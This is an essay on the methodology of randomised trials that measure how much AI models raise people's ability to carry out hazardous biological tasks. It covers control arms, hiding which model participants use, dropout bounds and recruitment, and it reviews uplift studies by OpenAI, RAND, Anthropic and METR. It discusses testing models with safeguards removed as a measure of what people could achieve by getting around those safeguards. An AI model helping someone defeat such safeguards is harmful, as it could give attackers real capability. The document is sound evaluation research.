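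A questionnaire is an inexpensive way to measure what participants think of their assigned method. Psychotherapy researchers often use the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, which Grant Devilly and Thomas Borkovec published in 2000. It measures credibility, which is how logical and convincing a treatment seems, and expectancy, which is how much improvement the patient anticipates. The two can differ in an uplift trial, since a control participant may think that searching the internet is a sensible way to learn laboratory work and still expect to fail.

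Before assignment, researchers can ask everyone to estimate their chance of finishing the task with AI and without it. Immediately after assignment, they can ask each person to estimate again for the condition they received and to rate their disappointment from 0 to 10. Any change in the estimate reflects the assignment alone, because nobody has started the task. Active Site first asked about AI's usefulness at the fifth session, too late to separate the effect of assignment from the effect of experience. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, a critique of a psychedelic trial, recommends measuring expectations throughout a study, since they can shift as people gain experience.

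Using these answers to compare equally confident people in different arms may not remove the effect of belief. In the second puzzle experiment, people who expected more from the supposed AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28). But Kosch and colleagues did not randomly assign how much each person expected from the AI, so something else about the people with higher expectations may explain their improvement.

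Adjusting for beliefs that people form after assignment can also create bias where there was none. Take the trial with 100 people per arm, half of them experienced. Without AI, experienced people succeed 35% of the time and the others 5%. Suppose AI has no effect on success but makes everyone who has it confident, while in the control arm only the experienced people are confident. The overall success rate is 20% in both arms, which correctly shows no effect. Among confident people, the rate is 20% in the AI arm and 35% in the control arm. An analysis that adjusts for confidence would therefore show AI reducing success by 15 percentage points, because it compares everyone in the AI arm with only the experienced people in the control arm.

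Adjusting for participants' confidence can also remove some of the tool's real benefit. The MDMA critique cites a distinction between benign unblinding, in which patients guess their treatment because it is working, and malicious unblinding, in which side effects reveal it. Confidence halfway through an uplift trial is often benign in this sense, since participants have good reason to feel confident when the tool is helping their experiments succeed.

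Assignment could not have influenced answers that participants gave beforehand, so analysts can safely adjust for those answers, or use them to check whether the measured uplift is larger among people who expected more from AI. A small trial will rarely have enough participants for the second check.

### Pay and recruitment

Unlike hourly pay, a bonus for each completed step gives both arms a reason to keep working. It also gives control participants a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so larger bonuses call for stricter control of devices.

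The form of the bonus can also affect effort. Morabito and colleagues paid $10 for the best submission on each task. If an uplift trial ran a single contest across both arms, control participants who expected AI users to win would have little reason to try, though the most competitive among them might try unusually hard. Paying participants who reach a fixed standard avoids making the arms compete.

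Recruitment material can make disappointment worse. An advertisement for a study of "how much AI boosts your abilities" attracts people who want to use AI and leads them to expect the AI arm to do better. Researchers could instead describe the study as a comparison of two sets of resources for learning laboratory skills. The consent form must still explain that some participants will not get AI, but it can add that nobody knows which arm will do better. Active Site's results make that statement credible, since slightly more people completed the core sequence in the control arm than in the AI arm.

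Neutral wording won't remove beliefs that people bring with them. Participants in the letter experiment expected to do better with AI even when the researchers told them it made performance worse. Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 people online and made about half of them pass a quiz on it. Those people no longer expected more correct answers with AI than without, but they still expected to be faster.

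After assignment, staff can use one script for both arms and avoid commiserating with the control arm. If researchers want to offer control participants something extra, a payment or a general course on AI after the trial is safer than a chance to repeat the task with the tool, because participants who expect a second attempt might put less effort into the first.

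## What should the comparison group receive?

The measured uplift depends on what the comparison group receives as much as on the AI system. Researchers could provide a tutor, extra training or an older model instead of the internet alone, and the trial would measure something different in each case. Psychotherapy researchers have long faced a similar choice, because they have no true placebo to offer.

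### How the control changes a therapy's apparent benefit

The five main kinds of control in psychotherapy trials are no treatment, a waiting list, usual care, an attention control and an active comparator. Usual care is whatever help patients would ordinarily receive. *Network meta-analysis of randomised trials of pharmacological, psychotherapeutic, exercise and collaborative care* describes an attention control as one in which people spend as much time with a professional as the treated group but don't receive the therapy's specific content. An active comparator is another treatment supported by evidence.

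Drug researchers usually have an obvious option, a placebo. In *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments*, all the control groups in drug trials took a placebo pill, whereas the 62 control groups in psychotherapy trials were 14 waiting lists, 28 usual-care groups and 20 others.

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials with 41,480 participants to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. Therapy beat a waiting list by 0.95 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.04) but usual care by only 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71). The gap remained after adjusting for differences in the therapies, patients and recruitment. Treated patients improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial. Control patients improved by 0.37 on a waiting list and 0.64 in usual care, so therapy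 looked better against a waiting list mainly because the people waiting did worse. An earlier analysis by the same research group found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between the two controls, about the same as the difference between antidepressants and a placebo.

Usual care varies widely between trials, however, which may explain why findings differ on how it compares with a waiting list. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a review by Mohr and colleagues, who found the largest effects in trials with either a waiting list or usual care, moderate effects with no treatment or a placebo, and the smallest with active controls. But Cuijpers and colleagues found a clear gap between usual care and the waiting list. "Internet only" could vary as much as usual care does. Active Site banned messaging and posting on forums, for example, but another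 trial might allow both.

Control groups also differ in which effects they control for. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, an untreated or waiting group controls for natural recovery and for the effects of being observed and repeatedly tested, but not for the expectation of benefit. *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* reports that researchers have disagreed enough about which control group to use that the US National Institutes of Health formed an expert panel to develop a framework for choosing one.

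### Researchers who prefer one treatment

Researchers who favour one treatment may unintentionally give the comparison group a worse version of the alternative. Psychotherapy researchers call this preference allegiance. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways allegiance could affect results, including training therapists poorly and not publishing negative findings.

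Munder and colleagues examined 79 direct comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* reports that they found a stronger association between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and the results in studies with weaker methods. This suggests that allegiance biases results partly through poor comparison conditions. A correlation between allegiance and results would not show this on its own, since researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials found that it worked.

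In an uplift trial, researchers who expect a large effect might write careful prompting guides for the AI arm and leave the control arm to search without help. Those who expect a small effect might give both arms an excellent textbook. AI developers have reasons to want either result, because they can use a large effect to advertise the model's capability and a small one to avoid expensive safeguards.

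In some psychotherapy trials, each treatment's advocates plan and supervise its arm, a remedy that *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes. An uplift trial could ask someone skilled at searching the scientific literature to design the control arm's training and materials and make that arm as strong as the protocol allows.

### The options for an uplift trial

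Suppose 30% of people succeed with the AI system under test. The table uses invented success rates to show how the measured uplift could change depending on what the comparison group receives.

| What the comparison group receives | Nearest psychotherapy control | Success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | No treatment | 20% | 10 points |
| Internet without AI, then the AI system after the trial | Waiting list | 17% | 13 points |
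| Internet and whatever AI tools they normally use | Usual care | 25% | 5 points |
| Internet and as many hours of training as the AI arm | Attention control | 22% | 8 points |
| The same AI system with safeguards | Active comparator | 24% | 6 points |
| An older or weaker model | Active comparator | 26% | 4 points |
| Internet and a human tutor | Active comparator | 36% | −6 points |

If the AI arm takes a course on using the tools, the control arm needs equal training time. Active Site gave everyone the same course. Researchers could instead give the control arm an equally long course on searching databases and reading papers, but its participants would then be better prepared than most people who rely on the internet.

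Comparing AI with a human tutor sets a more demanding standard and makes the result easier to interpret. If people do as well with an AI system as with ten hours of teaching from a biologist, a policymaker can judge how valuable access is. The comparison is also directly relevant to Anthropic's newer threshold, which concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. But it requires a large trial. If 30% of people would succeed with either kind of help, researchers would need about 330 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the AI arm does no more than 10 percentage points worse. They would also need several tutors, since one might be unusually good or bad.

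Comparing a model with and without safeguards shows how much protection the safeguards provide. Such a trial would suit the safeguarded Fable and less restricted Mythos versions of a model, most recently those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The difference can be large. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. A trial of an unprotected model therefore measures what people could do if they got around the safeguards, which may be far more than the public version allows.

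### Hiding which model people have

Researchers can often hide which AI system a participant is using, even though they cannot hide whether the participant has one. They give everyone a chatbot with the same interface and instructions, and software randomly connects each person to one of two models without naming it. Because everyone gets AI, no group is disappointed at missing out, and both arms start with the same expectations. This is probably the most useful partial remedy for the lack of blinding. It also prevents a problem seen in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, where a model's reputation changed how people used it.

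Participants may still work out which model they have. A weaker model may make more obvious mistakes or answer at a different speed, and some models give their name when asked. Researchers can match the speed and filter out the name. Refusals are harder to disguise, and in a comparison of models with and without safeguards, they are part of what the trial tests. Researchers could ask participants to guess their model, both early and at the end, to measure how well the blinding worked.

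A trial that compares two models does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. If people succeed equally often with both, the models may both help a great deal or not at all. Psychotherapy trials that compare two treatments have the same problem. *Effectiveness of psychotherapeutic, pharmacological, and combined treatments for chronic depression* notes that comparing two active treatments may allow researchers to rank them, while untreated or placebo controls provide evidence of whether a treatment works. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* notes that a comparison between therapies leaves the size of the placebo effect unknown.

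Adding an internet-only arm supplies the missing baseline. With the invented success rates from the table:

new model − internet = (older model − internet) + (new model − older model)

10 points = 6 points + 4 points

Discouragement in the internet arm could distort the 6-point difference but not the 4-point difference, because both groups in the second comparison have AI. But small differences between models require large trials to detect. A trial needs about 290 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, and nearly 2,000 per arm for the same chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 30%. Hiding which model participants have is therefore most practical for short computer-based tasks or for models that differ greatly.

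### The planning studies of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students on planning tasks. The control group had only the internet, while the treatment group also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The study found no statistically significant effect.

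*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared plans by people who had only the internet with plans by people who also had one of two language models. The 36 participants ranged from novices to experts. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

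OpenAI's result is therefore closer to a measure of what its model could do, while RAND's reflects what users could get from a model with safeguards in place. Because the tasks and participants also differed, comparing the two studies can't show how much the safeguards mattered. To measure that, a trial would need to test the same model with and without safeguards.

### A large effect on computer-based biology

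Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2026. Their novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the risk ratio is closer to 3.5.

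The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to do coding tasks with or without AI. The ten people who alternated between the two conditions answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight task sets. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but the results for those six sets depend on very few people. These participants also repeatedly lost access to tools they had just been using, unlike someone who had never had them.

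The coding participants earned $50 an hour and the others $28. Most of those doing written tasks were staff who got no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues say this left them little incentive to cheat, but they also had little financial reason to persist. Anyone could stop early if they decided they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. After each control task, the researchers asked which roadblocks an AI model might have helped to overcome, which could have reminded people what they were missing before their next control task. Some of the gap may therefore come from people giving up sooner without AI, although that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 17%.

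The study also compared AI-assisted novices with experts who had no AI. The novices scored higher on a virology test (0.277 against 0.222) and a human pathogens test (0.413 against 0.310), but lower on a molecular biology test (0.253 against 0.325). But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. A fair test of whether AI can replace expertise would give both groups the same amount of time.

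Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492, nearly twice the novices' score. Testing the models alone costs little and shows whether participants are getting the most from the models.

### A laboratory trial in which experts helped both arms

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a trial with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. The task was to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. It took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

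On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Laboratory tests confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size in such small groups.

A specialist offered help to anyone in either arm who got stuck, so the trial compared AI plus an expert with the internet plus an expert. This probably narrowed the gap between the arms, since the people who struggled most had the most opportunity to get help. Romero-Severson and colleagues caution against treating the control arm's success as a true measure of how hard the task was.

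They recommend that researchers add obstacles, such as tight deadlines, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, so that fewer people can finish without AI. This would make uplift easier to detect. But choosing obstacles because AI can help overcome them also partly determines the size of the uplift, so researchers should base the obstacles on a realistic account of what an attacker would face.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

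In 2026, Anthropic tested its models with biologists who had doctorates or equivalent training. In the test of Claude Mythos Preview, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

Twelve people using Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, while ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the Mythos group. Mythos Preview also completed the task five times with extra tools and no human participant, averaging 4.0 critical failures.

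Borrowing a comparison group from an earlier trial is risky because the conditions may differ. Ten people in an earlier trial used Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor. But they had four days to complete the task, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic warns that differences in conditions may have affected the results.

Anthropic's trial had groups using Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 or only the internet, which are the groups a trial with hidden model names would need. But Anthropic does not explain how it assigned people to groups or whether they knew which model they had. Anyone who knew they were using an unreleased model might have expected more of it.

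For later models, Anthropic relied more on people's judgments about what would have happened without AI. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that non-experts did significantly better on chemistry tasks than an internet-only group. But in the biology trial, all five teams of three used the model, and Anthropic reports how much they felt it had helped. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders estimated that the plans teams produced in 16 hours with AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. Such estimates can't replace a control arm because people can misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's study did.

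The crop exercise did compare types of expert. Each of the six teams paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic concludes that access to the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but no teams worked without the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

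Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five teams, one unusually strong biologist could change which kind scored higher. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

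### What "without AI" now means

An internet-only group was easier to define when OpenAI and RAND ran their studies, before Google put AI summaries at the top of search results. Zhang and colleagues had control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries, and Active Site blocked the summaries. With either approach, participants can still find AI-written articles online and use what they learned from chatbots before the trial. In practice, "without AI" now means that participants may not consult a model during the trial.

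Researchers should also check what the control arm actually receives. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations for stroke research, calls for trial reports to describe both the planned control condition and the one participants received. In an uplift trial, researchers could use browser logs to check how often AI summaries got past the filters.

Blocking the comparison group from using AI makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. Without the newest model, a would-be attacker could still use older models, rival companies' models or models that run on their own computer. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know what it would add to the best tools already available.

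Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss how small increases accumulate. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, no single release looks important, but together they raise it from 20% to 40%. Each developer could also justify a release by pointing to its rivals' models. A fixed baseline avoids both problems. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much less capable. A control arm in 2026 can only approximate that baseline because the web has changed.

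If resources allow, a trial could have three groups: one with internet access but no AI, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. The names of both models would be hidden. Comparing the new model with internet access alone would show how far AI has raised the risk overall, and comparing it with the existing model would show how much the new release adds.

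## Who refuses to be randomised, and who drops out?

A control arm needs people willing to work without AI, and by late 2025 they were getting harder to find among software developers. People invited to an open-label trial know they may be randomly assigned to work without the tool, so some refuse to join and others leave after being assigned to the control arm. Refusals before assignment change whom the result describes but leave the arms comparable, while departures after assignment can make the arms differ.

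### Developers who would not work without AI

The clearest example comes from two experiments by METR. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

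Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Dropped tasks probably don't explain that result. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who dropped no tasks by accident, and saw nothing unusual about the tasks dropped on purpose. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the imbalance is only weak evidence that anyone avoided the no-AI tasks.

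The second experiment began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Participants could choose their own tasks and earned $50 an hour, but they had to do half of the work without AI.

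Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

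| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

METR considers the late-2025 figures a likely lower bound on the time AI saves, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the highest expected savings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the experiment will find only 10%. Unfinished tasks probably lower the estimate too, because if developers abandon the no-AI tasks that are taking longest, working without AI will look faster than it is.

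But developers withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and the first experiment showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. A blogger's reanalysis of the second dataset, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that the expectations were somewhat informative. TFD estimated a saving of 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much, which raised the overall saving from 6% in the observed data to about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, so the 20% is closer to a generous guess than a correction. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but nobody knows its size.

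METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, though lower pay probably contributed too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made the time spent on each task hard to record.

### What METR did next

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same task. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to join, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

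Most misuse trials already set the task and assign people to one arm for the whole study, so participants can't withhold tasks. But researchers can introduce a similar bias when they choose the task. METR (2026) imagines a programmer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time needed for code, so the programmer now writes eight pieces of code a day along with the four documents. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the programmer divides their time well, the gain in the value of their work lies between the two figures. Similarly, a misuse task chosen from what attackers attempted before AI may understate how much AI helps them, while one designed around AI's strengths may overstate it.

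In early 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, which didn't require anyone to give up AI. Their median estimates were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR (2026) warns that the answers may not match reality. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers that figure weak evidence, but it suggests that paying skilled people to work without AI could be expensive. METR adds that trials may become more costly as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

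METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal evidence instead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions the way TFD checked the experiment.

### Four designs for people with strong preferences

Medical researchers have long had trouble recruiting people who care which treatment they get. In *The clinically-integrated randomized trial*, Vickers and Scardino cite a review estimating that fewer than 1% of eligible patients typically join surgical trials. They note that a trial of two very different operations can include only patients without a strong preference for either.

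Researchers have developed several designs to deal with this. The table uses invented complications to show how many people each design might need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%.

| Design | Effect it estimates | Complication | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | Assignment to AI, among people who accept either arm | None | 580 |
| Randomisation before consent | Assignment to AI, including people who refuse their assignment | 40% of the control arm insist on using AI | 1,710 |
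| Partially randomised preference trial | Assignment to AI, among people without a strong preference | Half of the volunteers choose for themselves | 1,160 |
| Two-stage trial | Assignment to AI, overall and by preference | Half of the volunteers go into a choice group | 1,160 |
| Trial within a cohort | An offer of AI | 10% turn down the offer | 710 |

The biostatistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomisation before consent in 1979. In his original design, doctors ask for consent only from patients assigned to the new treatment, and everyone else gets standard care without hearing about the trial. In a later version, doctors tell patients in both groups their assignment and let them refuse it. A large American trial of breast-conserving surgery adopted this version after few women agreed to join, and the Estonian hormone trials also assigned women before inviting them. Researchers compare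 people by their original assignment, so refusals shrink the measured effect. Suppose 20% of participants succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If 40% of the control arm insist on using AI, that arm's success rate rises to 24% and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 6.

Zelen's original version does not suit hazardous tasks. Hospital patients would have received standard care anyway, but participants in an uplift trial would attempt the task only because researchers recruited them, so people in both arms have to consent to the work and its risks. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, generally lets an ethics board waive or alter consent only if the research poses no more than minimal risk. A short computer exercise might qualify, but weeks of laboratory work probably would not. The later version is easier to justify because everyone learns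 their assignment before agreeing to start. But researchers would have to let people who refuse the control condition use AI and still count their results in the control arm.

In a partially randomised preference trial, which the psychologists Chris Brewin and Clare Bradley proposed in 1989, researchers give people with a strong preference the option they want and randomise everyone else. A Scottish trial of two methods of abortion used this design, and about half of the women were willing to accept either method. Comparing the people who chose for themselves is no more reliable than any other non-random comparison, because experienced people may be more likely to choose AI. The design raises few consent problems, but for a hazardous task researchers would want to screen anyone who insists on having a model without safeguards.

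The statistician Gerta Rücker described the two-stage design in 1989. Researchers first randomise people into two groups, then let one group choose its treatment and randomise the other between treatments. A trial of exposure therapy and the drug sertraline for post-traumatic stress disorder used this design with 200 patients.

Suppose that in the choice group, 80% of people choose AI and 31% of them succeed, while 28% of those who choose to work without it succeed. In the other group, 30% succeed with AI and 20% without. That 20% is an average over people with both preferences, so the success rate without AI among people who would have chosen it, x, follows from:

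20 = 0.8x + 0.2 × 28, so x = 18

AI therefore raises the success rate by 13 points (from 18% to 31%) among people who want it. The same calculation gives a loss of 2 points among those who don't. Both estimates assume that people who get the condition they prefer do equally well whether they chose it or were randomly assigned to it. The estimate for the smaller group is very imprecise, because the calculation divides by 0.2 and so multiplies the random error in the AI arm's rate by five.

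A two-stage trial needs only ordinary consent, but every participant must accept that they may have to work without AI. It can measure how much preferences matter among people who join, but it doesn't help recruit the developers who turned METR down.

Clare Relton and colleagues proposed trials within cohorts in 2010. In this design, researchers follow a large group over time, offer a new treatment to a random sample, and compare everyone offered it with everyone who was not. In a Dutch trial of exercise after breast cancer, only about half of the women accepted the offer. At that rate, the trial in the table would need about 2,200 people instead of 710.

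The cohort design avoids demoralisation because control participants don't learn that others received an offer. But they keep using their usual tools, so the design is better suited to measuring what a new model adds to existing AI than to comparing AI with no AI. When people join the cohort, they can agree that researchers may select them at random for later offers. This advance consent could work for planning exercises or hacking competitions. For hazardous laboratory work, people would still need to consent to the task itself, and an ethics board would have to accept that control participants don't know about the AI arm.

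For a hazardous task, the simpler change of assigning two people to AI for every one in the control arm may be better than any of these designs. Vickers and Scardino suggest attracting patients by giving them a higher chance of getting whichever treatment is doing better so far, but an uplift trial could fix the ratio from the start. The two-to-one ratio would require about 625 people instead of 580, and volunteers would have a two-thirds chance of getting the tool.

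### Volunteers are not attackers

People who agree to take part have to stand in for attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible" and assumes that most studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and already familiar with AI. Some trials have used people who were easy to reach or already trusted, such as the Los Alamos employees in that laboratory trial and the staff in the study by Zhang and colleagues. These people probably know more about how research works than many attackers would.

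Amazon's large study of planning tasks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), set a maximum level of participant knowledge for each type of weapon and, except for nuclear weapons, a minimum. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The researchers invited over 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the final data include 527, about one in 13 of those invited. Many of the others may have been ineligible, so this is not a refusal rate, but people who answer such an invitation are presumably more curious about AI or weapons than most students.

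Gupta and colleagues also gave participants a one-page profile of a fictional attacker, with a life history and a motive, and a scenario that limited the attacker's budget. Volunteers can learn from a profile what an attacker wants, but it can't make them willing to spend months on the task or risk prison for it. Security checks will also exclude some of the people most like attackers, and people who find the exercise repugnant won't take part.

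These differences could make AI look more or less useful than it is. A determined attacker might eventually solve problems without AI that a volunteer would give up on, in which case the trial would overstate the uplift. But AI might help most with problems that appear only after weeks of work, and the trial would then understate the uplift because few volunteers would get that far.

Researchers can adjust for the traits they measure. In the hypothetical trial, half of the participants have relevant experience. AI raises the success rate from 35% to 45% among them and from 5% to 15% among the rest, so the overall rate rises from 20% to 30%. If only a fifth of likely attackers had such experience, the overall rate among attackers would rise from 11% to 21%. The difference is still 10 percentage points, but the risk ratio is 1.9 instead of 1.5. Researchers cannot adjust for commitment to causing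 harm, because nobody in the trial has it.

### When people leave after assignment

Short online studies lose few people. The two studies in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomised 8,412 and 10,317 participants and lost 4.0% and 2.9% of them after assignment, with no sign that the losses differed between conditions.

Researchers usually test whether the dropout rate depends on the assigned arm. In the second study of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 7.9% of the control group dropped out, compared with 10.3% of people who received a general warning about AI persuasion and 11.6% of those who received a specific one. The difference between the specific-warning group and the control group was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.064), and excluding the specific-warning group barely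 changed the study's combined result.

Testing for a difference in dropout rates between arms offers little reassurance in a small trial. With 100 people per arm, even rates of 10% and 20% would only just differ significantly. Similar rates also don't prove that similar people left. The AI arm might lose people who find the chatbot frustrating, while the control arm loses people who resent not having one.

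Suppose 90 of 100 people remain in the AI arm and 36 of them succeed, while 75 of 100 remain in the control arm and 24 succeed. Among those who remain, the success rates are 40% and 32%, a difference of 8 percentage points. But the 90 people in the AI arm include 15 who would have dropped out if they had been in the control arm, and nobody can tell who they are.

The economist David Lee published a method for this problem in 2009, in a study of how job training affects wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. The method removes the surplus participants from the arm that kept more, first assuming they were its most successful members and then assuming they were its least successful.

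- If all 15 succeeded, removing them leaves 21 successes among 75 people, or 28%. The difference is 28 − 32 = −4 points.
- If all 15 failed, removing them leaves 36 successes among 75 people, or 48%. The difference is 48 − 32 = +16 points.

The true effect therefore lies between −4 and +16 points, before allowing for chance, which adds a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way to each bound. The bounds apply only to people who would have stayed in the trial whichever arm they were assigned to, about three quarters of the participants.

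Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which here means that assignment to the AI arm may keep some people in the trial but drives out no one who would have stayed in the control arm. This could fail if some participants left because dangerous answers from an unguarded model disturbed them, or because they lost patience with the tool. When both arms lose equal numbers, the bounds shrink to a single figure, but only because monotonicity then implies that the same people would have left either arm.

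Without that assumption, researchers can calculate bounds on the difference between the arms for all 200 people by considering the most extreme outcomes for those who left. If all ten people who left the AI arm would have failed and all 25 who left the control arm would have succeeded, the difference is 36 − 49 = −13 points. In the opposite case, it is 46 − 24 = +22 points.

Active Site counted unfinished tasks as failures. Doing the same here gives success rates of 36% and 24%, a difference of 12 points. This method includes every participant in a single figure, and it makes sense if giving up is a real failure, as it would be for an attacker who abandons a plan. But it treats every departure as a result of the task's difficulty. If ten control participants left only because they had been assigned to the control group, and four of them would have succeeded, the difference should have been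 8 points.

Keeping in touch with people who leave helps more than any of these calculations. The distance between Lee's bounds is the surplus of people remaining in the larger group divided by the number remaining in the smaller group, here 15/75, or 20 points. If ten of the 25 control participants who left came back for a paid final assessment, the surplus would fall to five and the distance to about 6 points.

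## How should a trial separate learning from the effect of AI?

Participants in a trial that lasts days or weeks get better at the task with or without AI. Researchers have to account for practice at the task, practice with the AI system, and knowledge participants gain from the AI's answers.

Practice at the task helps both arms. If the arms are separate groups of people, it favours neither, though it can widen or narrow the gap between them. Practice distorts the result when the same people work first in one condition and then in the other, because they start the second condition with experience from the first.

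Only participants in the AI arm practice using the AI system, and they learn to write better prompts and spot bad answers. This learning is part of the effect of access, but how much of it a trial captures depends on the trial's length. An attacker with months would get far more practice than a volunteer gets in an afternoon.

Knowledge gained from AI is also part of its effect. Someone who learns from a chatbot why their cells keep dying can later use that knowledge without the chatbot. This biases the comparison only if researchers later have the same person work without AI and treat the result as typical of people who never had it.

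One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use a newly launched model after a few more years of practice. A trial of any one length is unlikely to measure both.

### Why a short and a long trial can disagree

Surgeons also improve with practice, which makes it hard to decide when to test a new operation. Enthusiasts for the operation say it is too early for a fair trial while surgeons are still learning it. Once surgeons have learned it, the same enthusiasts are convinced that it works and consider a trial unethical. *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2001) describes this problem, which researchers call Buxton's law.

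One of the learning curves that Ramsay and colleagues list is a power law with a plateau:

T = a + b × n^(−c)

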